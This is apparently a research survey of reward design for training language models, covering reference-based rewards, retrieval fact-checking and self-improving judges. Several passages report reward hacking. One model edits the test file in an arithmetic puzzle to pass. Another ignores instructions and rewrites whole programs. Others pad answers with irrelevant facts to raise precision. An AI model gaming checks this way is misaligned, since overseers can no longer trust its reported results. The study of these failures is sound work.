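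A judge that ignores absurd references is helpful in training, but it may also reject a correct reference that is newer than its own knowledge. GPT-5 relies more on the reference, so its verdicts are better grounded but also more vulnerable to errors in the reference. For both kinds of judge, plausible errors are more dangerous than absurd ones because they are harder to notice and judges are more likely to accept them.

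*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that even judges given the correct reference answer can reward responses that have superficial features but no real content.

### What human demonstrations add

References can also show a model how people usually do a task, without requiring each response to match a particular one. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) combine this use of references with a correctness check. They train a second model, the discriminator, to distinguish the reference demonstrations from the first model's outputs. An output that fails the check gets zero reward. Otherwise, its reward is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that it is a demonstration.

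One task was to fix bugs in Python programs, with 22,000 human fixes as demonstrations. A model rewarded only for passing tests learned to rewrite whole programs, even though it was prompted not to. The tests don't measure the size of an edit, so any program that works passes. With the discriminator, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about as high as with tests alone, and the edits stayed about as small as human ones.

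For short stories, no program could check quality, so a judge compared each story with a human one from Reddit. After training on the judge's verdicts alone, more than half of the model's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. An ideal discriminator works against this kind of repetition, because it assigns an output with a given feature the probability

share of demonstrations with the feature ÷ (that share + share of model outputs with it)

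If the discriminator looked only at tone, an ominous story would score 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.50) = 0.17, and any other story would score 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.50) = 0.64. A feature equally rare in both groups gives a score of 0.5, so the discriminator doesn't necessarily penalize an unusual story the way BLEU would. With the discriminator, the model's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, according to GPT-5.5. Training on the judge alone gave a slightly higher win rate but much less variety.

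The third task was an arithmetic puzzle in which the model could cheat by editing the file that tested its answer. When the only reward came from passing the tests, it cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. With the discriminator, it cheated about 1% of the time, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini instead of people, and o4-mini cheated in 10% of them.

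This protection works only if the bad behavior is visible and rarer in the demonstrations than in the model's outputs. Cheating increased around step 30, and the researchers think the discriminator began to penalize it only once it was common. A false claim written in a convincingly human style could go unnoticed. The discriminator can also use irrelevant differences. When given whole stories, it relied heavily on length, so Damani and colleagues switched to summaries of plot, style and tone.

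### Who writes references and what they cost

Models write most references because this is cheap. Jiang and colleagues estimate that their extra references, keywords and style tests cost $21.36 for 10,000 prompts, excluding the first reference for each prompt, which came from an existing dataset. Shi and colleagues paid about $40 for 60,000 references from DeepSeek-V3. At ten minutes per reference, a person would need 10,000 hours to write that many. Existing datasets can supply some human writing, and people wrote 45.2% of the references in the pool from which Chang and colleagues drew their prompts.

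How well a reference answer works depends on the model that wrote it. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU matched human preferences more than 72% of the time with a single reference from a strong model, but only 60.9% of the time with one from the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Choosing the longer answer matched them 65.1% of the time. When Shi and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3's references with GPT-4o-mini's, their Llama model's AlpacaEval win rate dropped from 73.1% to 44.4%, though much of that drop came from the initial fine-tuning.

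Once the references exist, comparing text with them adds very little to training time. Each training step was 0.71% slower with RLVRR than with random rewards, compared with 6.43% slower with RLPR and 8.28% slower with the reward model. A judge that compares answers in pairs needs far more computation. Shi and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 60,000 prompts and compared every pair, which took 600,000 judgments.

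## Checking factual claims against retrieved evidence

Comparing a response with a reference answer can't expose a false claim about something the reference doesn't mention, such as the invented trial in the sore neck example. Some training systems therefore look up each factual claim in a response and base the reward on the evidence they retrieve.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evaluation tools behind these systems. FActScore (2023) splits a biography into single facts and checks them against Wikipedia. SAFE (2024) covers other subjects and searches the web instead. VeriScore (2024) extracts only claims that evidence could confirm, so it skips opinions. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) turns VeriScore into a training reward.

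### One long answer and its reward

One of the researchers' example questions is "What is the Bellevue Hospital Center?" Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they later trained, gave a long answer full of names, dates and figures. To score an answer, a larger Llama model splits it into separate claims. A program searches Google for each claim, and the larger model reads the results and labels the claim as supported or not. The table shows six claims from the Bellevue answer, labeled according to the researchers' account of the answer's errors.

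| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Bellevue is a public hospital in New York City | Supported |
| It is one of the oldest continuously operating hospitals in the US | Supported |
| It has a long history of psychiatric care | Supported |
| John Watts founded it | Not supported |
| Its founding was in 1738 | Not supported |
| Its emergency department has over 170,000 visits a year | Not supported |

The reward combines precision (the share of claims with support), level of detail and relevance:

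reward = S ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × R

S is the number of supported claims, and T is the total number of claims. R is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one written by the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

The extra 1 in the first term prevents division by zero. Amatya and colleagues note that it also slightly favors longer answers, because at equal precision an answer with more claims scores higher.

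### Shortened and padded answers

If the answer contained only these six claims, the model could raise its precision in several ways.

| Version of the answer | Supported claims | Precision | First term |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six claims | 3 of 6 | 50% | 0.43 |
| Only the three true claims | 3 of 3 | 100% | 0.75 |
| Only the first claim | 1 of 1 | 100% | 0.50 |
| The three true claims and 20 true facts about other hospitals | 23 of 23 | 100% | 0.96 |

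A developer wants the model to drop the false claims. But cutting the answer to one sentence also raises precision to 100%, and the shortened answer scores higher on the first term than the full answer. The detail term discourages such cuts, but it also rewards the 20 irrelevant facts, which only the relevance term can penalize.

In the main experiment, μ was 0.1, which only weakly discourages padding in a short answer. Adding three irrelevant facts to the three true claims raises the first term from 0.75 to 0.86, more than the relevance bonus. An answer with 29 supported and 11 unsupported claims, about the average after training, would need 22 irrelevant facts to gain more than the bonus. Padding therefore raises the reward most when the model can give few facts about the subject. An honest "I don't know" contains no claims, so its first two terms are zero.

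Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained models with different combinations of terms. The scores are averages over six benchmarks, and the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
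| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone didn't make answers less detailed here, perhaps because of the extra 1 in the denominator, but it did make them less relevant. Adding the detail term without the relevance term reduced relevance further. In an early experiment, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes wrote that it had few details and then listed facts about immigration law.

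The researchers chose the version with precision and relevance as their main model, so their main results come from a reward with no explicit term for detail. They didn't test a reward without precision, which would count true claims without penalizing false ones, so the model could add guesses freely.

A judge without retrieved evidence has a similar weakness. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a judge's quality ratings as the reward, and the share of incorrect claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. When they corrected a factual error in one response, the judge's score rose by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

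### Published and reproduced gains

The main model's precision rose by 23.1 points, and it made 23% more supported claims. Fine-tuning on the model's own most accurate answers, before reinforcement learning, produced nearly half of the gain in precision. Training on pairs of answers collected in advance, instead of on fresh responses, gave almost the same precision (67.8%) but a win rate of only 37.8%.

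Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods for improving factual accuracy, including this one. They used the same starting model and the released fine-tuning data. The table compares the two sets of results on biographies and on Alpaca-Fact, a set of factual requests from users.

| Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
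| Biographies, supported claims | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| Alpaca-Fact, precision | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% |
| Alpaca-Fact, supported claims | 30.7 → 36.9 | 20.0 → 18.1 |

The reproduced figures come from a run that left out the relevance term. A second run included it, and its long-form scores differed from the first run's by less than two points. In the original experiments, adding relevance to precision raised the win rate by 10.9 points. But the reproduction is a weak test of the relevance term, because training hardly changed the model in either run. The average reward rose by only 0.014 in the first run.

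The most obvious reason is that the reproduction did less training. It ran for 400 steps, about 11% of the original number, and trained a small adapter instead of all the model's weights. It also kept the original learning rate, although adapters usually need a higher one. Amatya and colleagues acknowledge the smaller training budget and say their run doesn't show whether the full method works.

However, the shorter reinforcement learning run can't explain the whole gap, because fine-tuning alone also helped less in the reproduction. It raised precision on biographies from 35.1% to 35.3%, compared with 25.9% to 36.5% in the original work. Differences in prompts, search results and scoring may have contributed, since even the untrained model's scores differ by about nine points.

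Two other teams had more success with VeriScore as a reward. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used a score that combines precision with the number of correct claims. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 61.5 to 68.0 and Qwen3-14B's from 67.5 to 69.2, while the 4B and 8B Qwen3 models got slightly worse. Chen, Asai and colleagues cut the share of incorrect claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers from 61.9% to 40.6%. But the model's AlpacaEval score for general helpfulness fell from 54.7 to 42.2, and the team found that it tended to write vague, high-level statements. Rewarding supported claims can evidently reduce errors, but the gain varies by model, and the answers may become less useful.

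Amatya and colleagues also found padding in their model's answers. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, their model wrote that it had no information on him and then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the first term of the reward. Across the biographies, though, irrelevant claims made up about 12% of supported claims before training and 11% after. On Alpaca-Fact, the share rose from 20% to 25%. The reward gives credit for padding, but this short run provides little evidence that the model learned to add more of it.

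### One verdict on the whole answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues use a checker that compares the whole answer with retrieved passages instead of counting claims. The reward is 1 if the checker finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. Extra true facts can't raise a score that is already 1, and "I don't know" also earns 1.

With this reward, the share of incorrect claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers fell to 37.5%, and its AlpacaEval score of 53.9 stayed close to the original. In biographies, the number of claims dropped from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On short questions, the model often declined to answer instead of guessing.

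The result may depend on the model and the measure. When Luo and colleagues retrained with this reward, Llama-3.1-8B improved by 6.6 points, but the 4B and 8B Qwen3 models barely changed. A model can also easily score well on this reward by saying very little. When Chen, Asai and colleagues used a weak penalty for drifting from the original model, their model gave short, uninformative answers.

The two kinds of reward treat missing evidence in opposite ways. VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported if the search finds nothing, so it penalizes true but obscure claims. The contradiction check accepts a claim unless a retrieved passage contradicts it. A claim about an invented trial could therefore pass, because few web pages would mention the trial, even to deny that it happened.

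### Judges that search for themselves

In the systems above, a fixed program decides when to search. A judge can also decide this itself. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to compare two long answers using tools that search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature. The judge can search several times before it picks the better answer.

Hu and colleagues made about 27,000 training pairs without human labels. A model wrote a question from a document, then answered it once with the document and once without. They assumed that the answer written with the document was better. They trained the judge with GRPO, rewarding it for picking the assumed better answer and giving it a bonus for choosing suitable tools.

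The judge gets the bonus only if its verdict is correct. Without any bonus, it stopped searching and guessed. When it could earn the bonus despite a wrong verdict, it searched too much.

| Judge | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 54.1% | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, prompted | 58.3% | 63.2% |
| 7B judges trained on the 27,000 pairs | 68.0% | 91.3% |

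The two 7B judges are the best comparison because they were trained on the same pairs. However, the tool-free judge had also received a different kind of training earlier, so search may not account for the whole 23-point difference.

The test pairs also came from the same procedure as the training pairs, so a judge could learn to recognize answers written without a document. In one published example, such an answer opens with a statement that the provided information doesn't discuss the topic. On two outside benchmarks, OpenReward averaged 78.5%, compared with 78.1% for a tool-free judge trained on 420,000 examples.

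OpenReward's advantage was also small when another model was trained on its choices. Hu and colleagues used each judge to select preference pairs for training a 7B model, then averaged the trained model's accuracy on three knowledge tests. The average rose from 45.9% to 48.0% with OpenReward and to 47.1% with a tool-free judge.

A judge model can search for evidence and still not base its verdict on it. In an example about foreign influences on Romanian culture, OpenReward ran one search, found material on Slavic influences, and chose the answer it had already called more detailed, though the search had confirmed little of that answer. OpenReward is also instructed to stop after two failed searches and give a verdict anyway, and such a verdict is no better grounded than one from a judge that doesn't search.

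Newer systems train the checking process more directly. *From Verdict to Process* (2026) rewards intermediate steps of fact-checking as well as the final verdict. *OpenFC* (2026) adds a small reward for efficient tool use and reduces it as redundant searches accumulate.

### Rubrics built from search results

A rubric built from retrieved material can catch omissions that checking an answer's claims would miss. For the sore neck question, a model could search for medical guidance before grading and turn the warning signs it finds into criteria. A reply that doesn't mention numbness would then lose points even if everything in it was true.

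DR Tulu (2025), a research assistant model from the Allen Institute for AI, learned from rubrics of this kind. A model writes the first criteria from search results, then adds more during training based on differences among the responses.

This approach needs far fewer searches, because one set of results serves every response to a question. But it can miss a trial invented in a response, since the criteria come from the search results rather than the response. A system could combine the two methods by using the rubric to detect omissions and looking up only the most important claims.

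### Errors in the evidence and its use

Two of the reproduction's authors labeled 300 claims by hand, using search results but without seeing VeriScore's labels. Among the claims they agreed on, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. Most of its errors were therefore false negatives, which make its precision scores too low.

The choice of source matters even more. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web supported. Broader sources cover more true claims, but they also include pages that repeat popular errors, which the reward may then reinforce.

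Relevant evidence can also mislead a checker. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. He received the 1921 prize in 1922, so pages about it mention both years. Shared names are another risk. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, Amatya and colleagues' model switched to the opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa and received credit for facts about the wrong person.

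When the retrieved passages don't contain the answer, a good judge should prefer a response that admits this. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* that untrained judges were only slightly better than chance at comparing responses against retrieved passages. They then made legal training pairs by removing the passage that answered each question and ranking an admission of insufficient evidence above an attempted answer. Their best training mix, which also included pairs with sufficient evidence, improved accuracy by up to 25.6 points.

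Splitting an answer into claims creates a different problem, because it removes the connections between them. Suppose the user with the sore neck also reports numb fingers. A reply could say that most neck pain improves without treatment and that stretching often helps. A claim-by-claim checker would give this reply a full score because both statements are true in general, but together they wrongly reassure someone who should see a doctor.

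A search can't settle whether an explanation is clear, whether the tone suits a worried patient, or whether a story is moving. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' relevance term depends on this kind of judgment, which the untrained Llama model makes without outside evidence.

### Searches, delay and cost

The original VeriScore took about two minutes to check a response, which is too slow for training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running the searches and model calls in parallel. They needed 32 H100 processors for the checking alone, as many as they used to update the model.

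Zheng and colleagues counted the searches that different checkers make. They also measured how often each checker accepts an unsupported claim on a benchmark with human labels.

| Checker | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without search | 0 | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 42.1% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 65.6% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 47.4% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50.3% |
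| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36.3% |
| EAVer, built on Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 35.9% |

More searches don't guarantee better checking. EAVer groups related claims, searches only for groups where its confidence is low, and keeps notes so that it can reuse evidence for later claims. Claude Opus 4.8 beat several search-based checkers on one benchmark without searching, but on a second benchmark it accepted 68.8% of unsupported claims, compared with 55.5% for VeriScore.

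VeriScore's error rate looks much higher in this table than in the hand-labeled sample. One likely reason is that Amatya and colleagues' annotators also worked from search results, so they could tell when VeriScore misread the evidence but not when the search missed the right page.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained on about 4,000 prompts with four responses each. At the rates in the table, checking those 16,000 responses would take about 307,000 searches with VeriScore, 1.7 million with SAFE and 50,000 with EAVer. Human checking would cost about $64,000, based on the estimate they quote of $4 per response.

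Saving web pages before training avoids live searches. For each prompt, Chen, Asai and colleagues stored up to ten pages found by searching with a known good response. Their checker compares the whole answer with passages from these pages in a single model call, and it processes responses at two to four times VeriScore's rate. However, the pages reflect what the good response discussed, so they may contain nothing that contradicts a claim the model invents on another topic during training.

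## Kimi K2 and judges trained on tasks with known answers

A search can check the facts in a condolence letter but not its tone, so any reward for tone depends on a judge. Outside evidence can help by improving that judge. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K2, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes how the model judges its own writing while also training as a judge on problems with known answers.

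### One cycle of Kimi K2's training

Before reinforcement learning began, Moonshot fine-tuned the model on public and in-house preference data to act as a judge. In each cycle, the model writes several responses to an open-ended prompt and compares them in pairs. It uses general rubrics on qualities such as clarity, along with rubrics that Moonshot's staff wrote for particular kinds of request. To counter two known tricks, further rules forbid a response from opening with praise for the user or explaining why it is a good response.

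Suppose the model writes four condolence letters, which makes six comparisons. *Kimi K2* doesn't specify how comparisons become a reward, so this example uses the share that each letter wins. Training then minimizes the average of

(reward − group mean − τ × log(new probability ÷ old probability))²

where τ controls how far the model may move. For a single letter, this is zero when its probability has changed by a factor of e^((reward − mean)/τ). The table uses τ = 1.

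| Letter | Comparisons won | Reward | Target change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | × 1.65 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | × 1.18 |
| C | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | × 0.85 |
| D | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | × 0.61 |

Unlike GRPO, this formula doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it doesn't magnify small gaps between scores. But a ranking can still magnify small differences in quality, because A gets 1 and D gets 0 even if the four letters are almost equally good.

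Meanwhile, the model attempts problems that a program can check, and Moonshot uses these attempts to update the judge. *Kimi K2* gives no formula for this step either. A simple version would pair a right solution with a wrong one and train the judge to prefer the right one. Two right and two wrong algebra solutions would make four pairs. Labeling them adds almost no work, because the program already checks those solutions for the model's own training. The updated judge then ranks the next batch of letters.

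The algebra answers can therefore affect a letter's reward only by changing the judge. No program checks anything in the letter.

*Kimi K2* credits this process with improvements in creative writing and other areas, but it includes no comparison with a judge that stayed fixed after the initial fine-tuning. In July 2025, the model ranked fifth overall and first among open models on LMSYS Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers. The ranking, based on more than 3,000 votes, is decent evidence that people liked the model's answers, but the pre-training, the human-written rubrics or the ordinary training on checkable problems could equally explain why.

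### From algebra to condolence letters

The method assumes that a model that gets better at judging checkable work also gets better at judging everything else. Some skills probably carry over. A judge that has learned to detect contradictions between steps of a proof may also detect them in an essay. A judge trained on many confident but wrong solutions may give less credit for a confident tone.

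But knowing the answer to an algebra problem doesn't help a judge decide whether a letter sounds sincere or how much doubt a doctor should express. Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics, which discourage disclaimers and hedging, may make the model sound more certain than it should. Practice on algebra seems unlikely to fix that, because correct algebra answers rarely need hedging.

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *J1* because they tested judges before and after training. They built 22,000 pairs of responses, each with a known or assumed winner. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the losing response had the wrong final answer. For 17,000 requests from real chatbot users, a model altered the request and answered the altered version. They treated that answer as the loser because it responded to something the user hadn't asked. They then trained the judge with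 GRPO, rewarding it for picking the winner.

The table shows accuracy on two sets of test pairs. In one, the better response is objectively correct. In the other, people voted for the response they preferred.

| Judge | Correctness | Human preference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.7% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after J1 training | 59.2% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B after J1 training | 72.9% | 66.3% |

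The small judge improved on both tests. The large one gained 7.2 points on correctness and 0.4 on human preference. The 0.4-point gain is within the margin of error for about 10,000 pairs. Since three-quarters of the large judge's training pairs came from ordinary user requests, this result casts doubt on the idea that judging skill transfers.

People disagree about which answers they prefer, so no judge can get close to 100% on the second test. But the limit is higher than 66%. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a much smaller 8B judge on preference data that drew heavily on human labels, and it scored 70.6% on the same test.

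J1 training did help on some subjective material. On RewardBench, another collection of response pairs, the 70B judge improved from 77.4% to 90.1% on difficult chat requests and from 77.6% to 91.9% on safety. Whitehouse and colleagues chose which version of the judge to keep by its RewardBench score, which inflates these figures a little, though probably not enough to explain gains this large. The results may be mixed because training on altered requests teaches a judge to notice when an answer doesn't address the request, which is less useful when both answers do and people simply like one better.

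*J1* doesn't test Moonshot's assumption directly, because it doesn't train a judge on the mathematics pairs alone. The small judge's gain on human preference may have come entirely from training on the user requests.

When Whitehouse and colleagues swapped the order of the two responses, the trained 70B judge changed its verdict on 21.9% of the correctness pairs. It picked the right response in both orders only 61.2% of the time. A training system that ranks responses in pairs, as Kimi K2's does, should compare each pair in both orders, because otherwise some of the reward depends on which response came first.

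### Judging research proposals

Research proposals are a harder test, because it can take months to find out whether one is good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between proposals for AI safety experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points. Other researchers' scores agreed with the benchmark about which proposal was better an estimated 77% of the time.

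Baig and colleagues report that the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels and the worst with about 41%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance. With 92 pairs, random guessing has a standard error of about 5 points, so even 60% is weak evidence of skill, especially since it is the highest score among many models.

Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, so a score below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a model tends to pick bad proposals. On a test this small, a judge guessing at random would score under 45% about one time in six.

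All of these models are very good at tasks with checkable answers, so being good at such tasks evidently doesn't guarantee agreement with experienced researchers about what is worth trying. But TASTE compares different finished models, whereas *J1* measures one judge before and after training on known answers. The researchers also had a chance to talk and change their minds, while the models chose straight away.

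TASTE's labels are opinions about experiments that may never be run, so a model could disagree with them and be right. On *TasteVal* (2026), which scores judgments about experiments against measured results, Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert baseline. The poor scores on TASTE may therefore be partly due to its use of opinions as labels.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models paid too much attention to how well each one answered it. Training on J1's altered requests also teaches a judge to look for relevance, so more such training might not help on these pairs.

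### J-Zero's improving judge

J-Zero provides the strongest evidence that a judge can improve without any known answers. In this self-play loop, Chu and colleagues keep training the judge on pairs of answers, assuming that the solver's answer is better than the proposer's and that an answer assembled from subtasks is better than one produced in a single pass.

Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions by asking Claude Opus 4.8 to pick the better response in each pair, and they excluded ties. The solver's answer beat the proposer's 87.9% of the time in the first iteration, but this fell to about 66% later as the tasks got harder. The assembled answer won 21.1% of the time at first. It passed 50% in the fourth iteration and later reached 70–80%, once the solver could handle the subtasks reliably.

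Each kind of pair made up half of the judge's training data, so only about 55% of the labels were right in the first iteration, barely better than random. The early labels seem to have done little harm, since for the first three iterations the solver improved at nearly the same rate as one with a frozen judge. After that, the solver with the frozen judge stopped improving, while the full system kept improving through all ten iterations. Two other self-play methods peaked at the second iteration.

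The table shows average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base on benchmarks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which other models graded.

| Training | Checkable | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Updated judge, without assembled answers | 53.2 | 18.7 |
| Updated judge, without solver–proposer pairs | 53.7 | 19.6 |
| Updated judge, both kinds of pair | 54.4 | 20.8 |

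Updating the judge helped on both, and the gain on checkable tasks is hard to attribute to fooling graders. The judge also improved on RM-Bench, an outside test of judges, where its accuracy on the hardest pairs rose from 85.1% to 89.9%. In those pairs, the better response has the plainer style. This improvement is useful because a judge that is swayed by polished style is easy to exploit.

Even so, the frozen judge alone produced 7.8 of the 9.5 points gained on checkable tasks and 6.8 of the 11.2 gained on open-ended ones, so most of the improvement came from what the judge could already do when training started.

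The size of the remaining effect is uncertain. Chu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a smaller 3B judge, and updating it added 0.6 points on checkable tasks and 2.8 on open-ended ones. But the solver trained with the frozen 3B judge scored 3.2 points higher on open-ended tasks than the one trained with the frozen 8B judge. If training with a weaker judge can produce a solver that scores that much higher, chance may explain much of the other differences too.

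Results also depended on which model was trained. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 1.9 points on checkable tasks and only 0.4 on open-ended ones. It had already been trained to follow instructions, whereas the Qwen models were base models without that training, so some of their large gains may reflect learning to answer like an assistant.

Ten iterations also amount to only 150 training steps for the solver, at 15 per iteration. In the rubric experiments with a deliberately planted bonus, models began exploiting it between steps 68 and 478. J-Zero's judge might have a weakness that 150 steps weren't enough to expose.

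As a safeguard against this, Chu and colleagues planned to stop a run when its average benchmark score fell in either category and to keep the last checkpoint before the drop. J-Zero's scores never fell in the main run, so the rule never took effect, but a developer who wanted the same protection would need outside tests.

### Human preferences in the starting judge

J-Zero's self-evolution loop starts "from zero data", as the title says, but its judge had already learned from a great deal of human judgment. Chu and colleagues started with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the judges from Liu and colleagues' project.

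Liu and colleagues collected pairs of responses from more than 40 public sources, some of which already had human labels. Over eight rounds, their annotators checked some of the pairs by hand, using search engines for factual claims and having a language model run code. Other language models labeled more pairs, with similar human-labeled examples in their prompts. After each round, the team found pairs where its current judge disagreed with the human labels, and looked for similar pairs to label next.

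This stage produced about a million pairs. The team then filtered and relabeled tens of millions more without further human work, guided partly by a second judge trained only on human-verified labels. The final training set had 26 million pairs. People reviewed few of them directly, but human decisions influenced the labels throughout.

J-Zero therefore shows that a judge already well trained on human preferences can keep improving for a while on labels from inside the loop, but not that such labels could produce a good judge without that training. Chu and colleagues suggest a future version in which one base model plays all three roles. If that judge began without preference training, the experiment would test whether the assumed orderings can replace human preferences or only build on them.

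## R-Zero and the narrowing of self-generated tasks

J-Zero needs a trained judge because its proposer writes open-ended tasks. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this need by restricting the proposer to mathematics, where a majority vote can supply the answers. The proposer and the solver start as copies of the same base model, and training uses no human-written problems.

The proposer's prompt asks for a new problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The solver answers each question ten times, and a program finds the most common answer. If p is the share of answers that match it, the proposer's reward is

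reward = 1 − 2|p − ½| − repetition penalty

with negative values set to zero. Without the penalty, the reward is 1 when half the answers match and 0 when they all do.

A program groups the questions in a batch by BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, and penalizes each question by its group's share of the batch. In a batch of 128, a question with 15 near-copies loses 16/128, or 0.125. The program compares only wording, and only within one batch, so the proposer can reuse an idea in new words or repeat a question in a later batch without increasing the penalty.

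After five updates, the proposer writes 8,000 questions. A task filter keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers match. The solver trains on them for 15 steps with a majority-vote reward, and then the cycle repeats.

Both the penalty and the filter matter. Without the penalty, Qwen3-4B-Base's average mathematics score after three cycles was 45.8 instead of 49.1. Without the filter, its average on general reasoning tests was 26.7 instead of 31.2, barely above the 26.3 it scored before training.

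### The bias toward answers that can match

Suppose a proposer could write any kind of task, and the solver answered each one eight times. Before the repetition penalty, R-Zero's formula would give these rewards:

| Task | Matching answers | p | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sum | 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Harder short-answer question | 4 of 8 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Essay | 1 of 8 | 1/8 | 0.25 |

Each essay matches only itself, so the prompt earns 0.25 whether the topic is dull or excellent.

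If a group contains two of the harder short-answer questions and two essay prompts, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.375. GRPO then gives the short-answer questions an advantage of +1 and the essay prompts −1, so the proposer becomes less likely to write essay prompts. The filter would keep essay prompts from the solver even sooner, starting in the first cycle, because it requires at least three matching answers among R-Zero's ten samples and an essay prompt has only one.

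The formula favors short-answer questions that divide the solver. Being easy to check isn't enough, since the easy sum earns less than the essay. But bad questions can also divide the solver. The answer to "How many even numbers are there between 2 and 10?" is 5 if the endpoints count and 3 if they don't. If the solver's responses split evenly between the two, the question earns the full reward and passes the filter, although it has no settled answer. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Skill Self-Play* that rewarding medium difficulty often leads a proposer to write ill-posed or unsolvable tasks.

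### Falling label accuracy

Huang, Yu and colleagues checked the majority-vote labels against answers from GPT-4o, using 200 questions from each of the first three cycles. A separate check used Gemini. The table shows the results of both checks and Qwen3-4B-Base's average mathematics score.

| Cycle | Mathematics score | Labels correct (GPT-4o) | Labels correct (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | | |
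| 1 | 48.1 | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69.0% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.5 | | 42.2% |

The two checks differ by 14 points in the third cycle, which is too much for sampling error alone to explain. Neither model is a perfect answer key, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But both checks show a steep decline, which is expected as the questions get harder and the solver's votes become less reliable.

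Using a single model for both roles made the decline worse. Label accuracy, as judged by Gemini, fell from 63.4% in the first cycle to 32.6% in the third, and the mathematics score peaked after the first cycle. Huang, Yu and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

Wrong labels don't fully explain why training eventually stopped helping. The 4B model was still improving in the third cycle, when about half its labels were wrong by Gemini's count. A 0.6B model peaked after the first cycle, when 70.6% of its labels were correct. Huang, Yu and colleagues suggest that training only on self-generated data may also reduce diversity or amplify the model's biases.

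### Diversity, length and difficulty

In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), who include several of R-Zero's developers, measured how R-Zero's questions changed during training. A diversity score based on distinct pairs of neighboring words fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps, despite the repetition penalty.

The score then rose again, but so did the length of the questions. These two invented questions show how length alone can raise such a score:

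- What is the sum of the first 20 odd numbers?
- Rosa, a librarian who loves puzzles, writes the first 20 odd numbers on blue cards. What is the sum of her numbers?

The first contains 9 distinct word pairs and the second contains 21, but both require computing the same sum, 400. A proposer that added a different story to every question would score well for diversity without introducing new mathematics.

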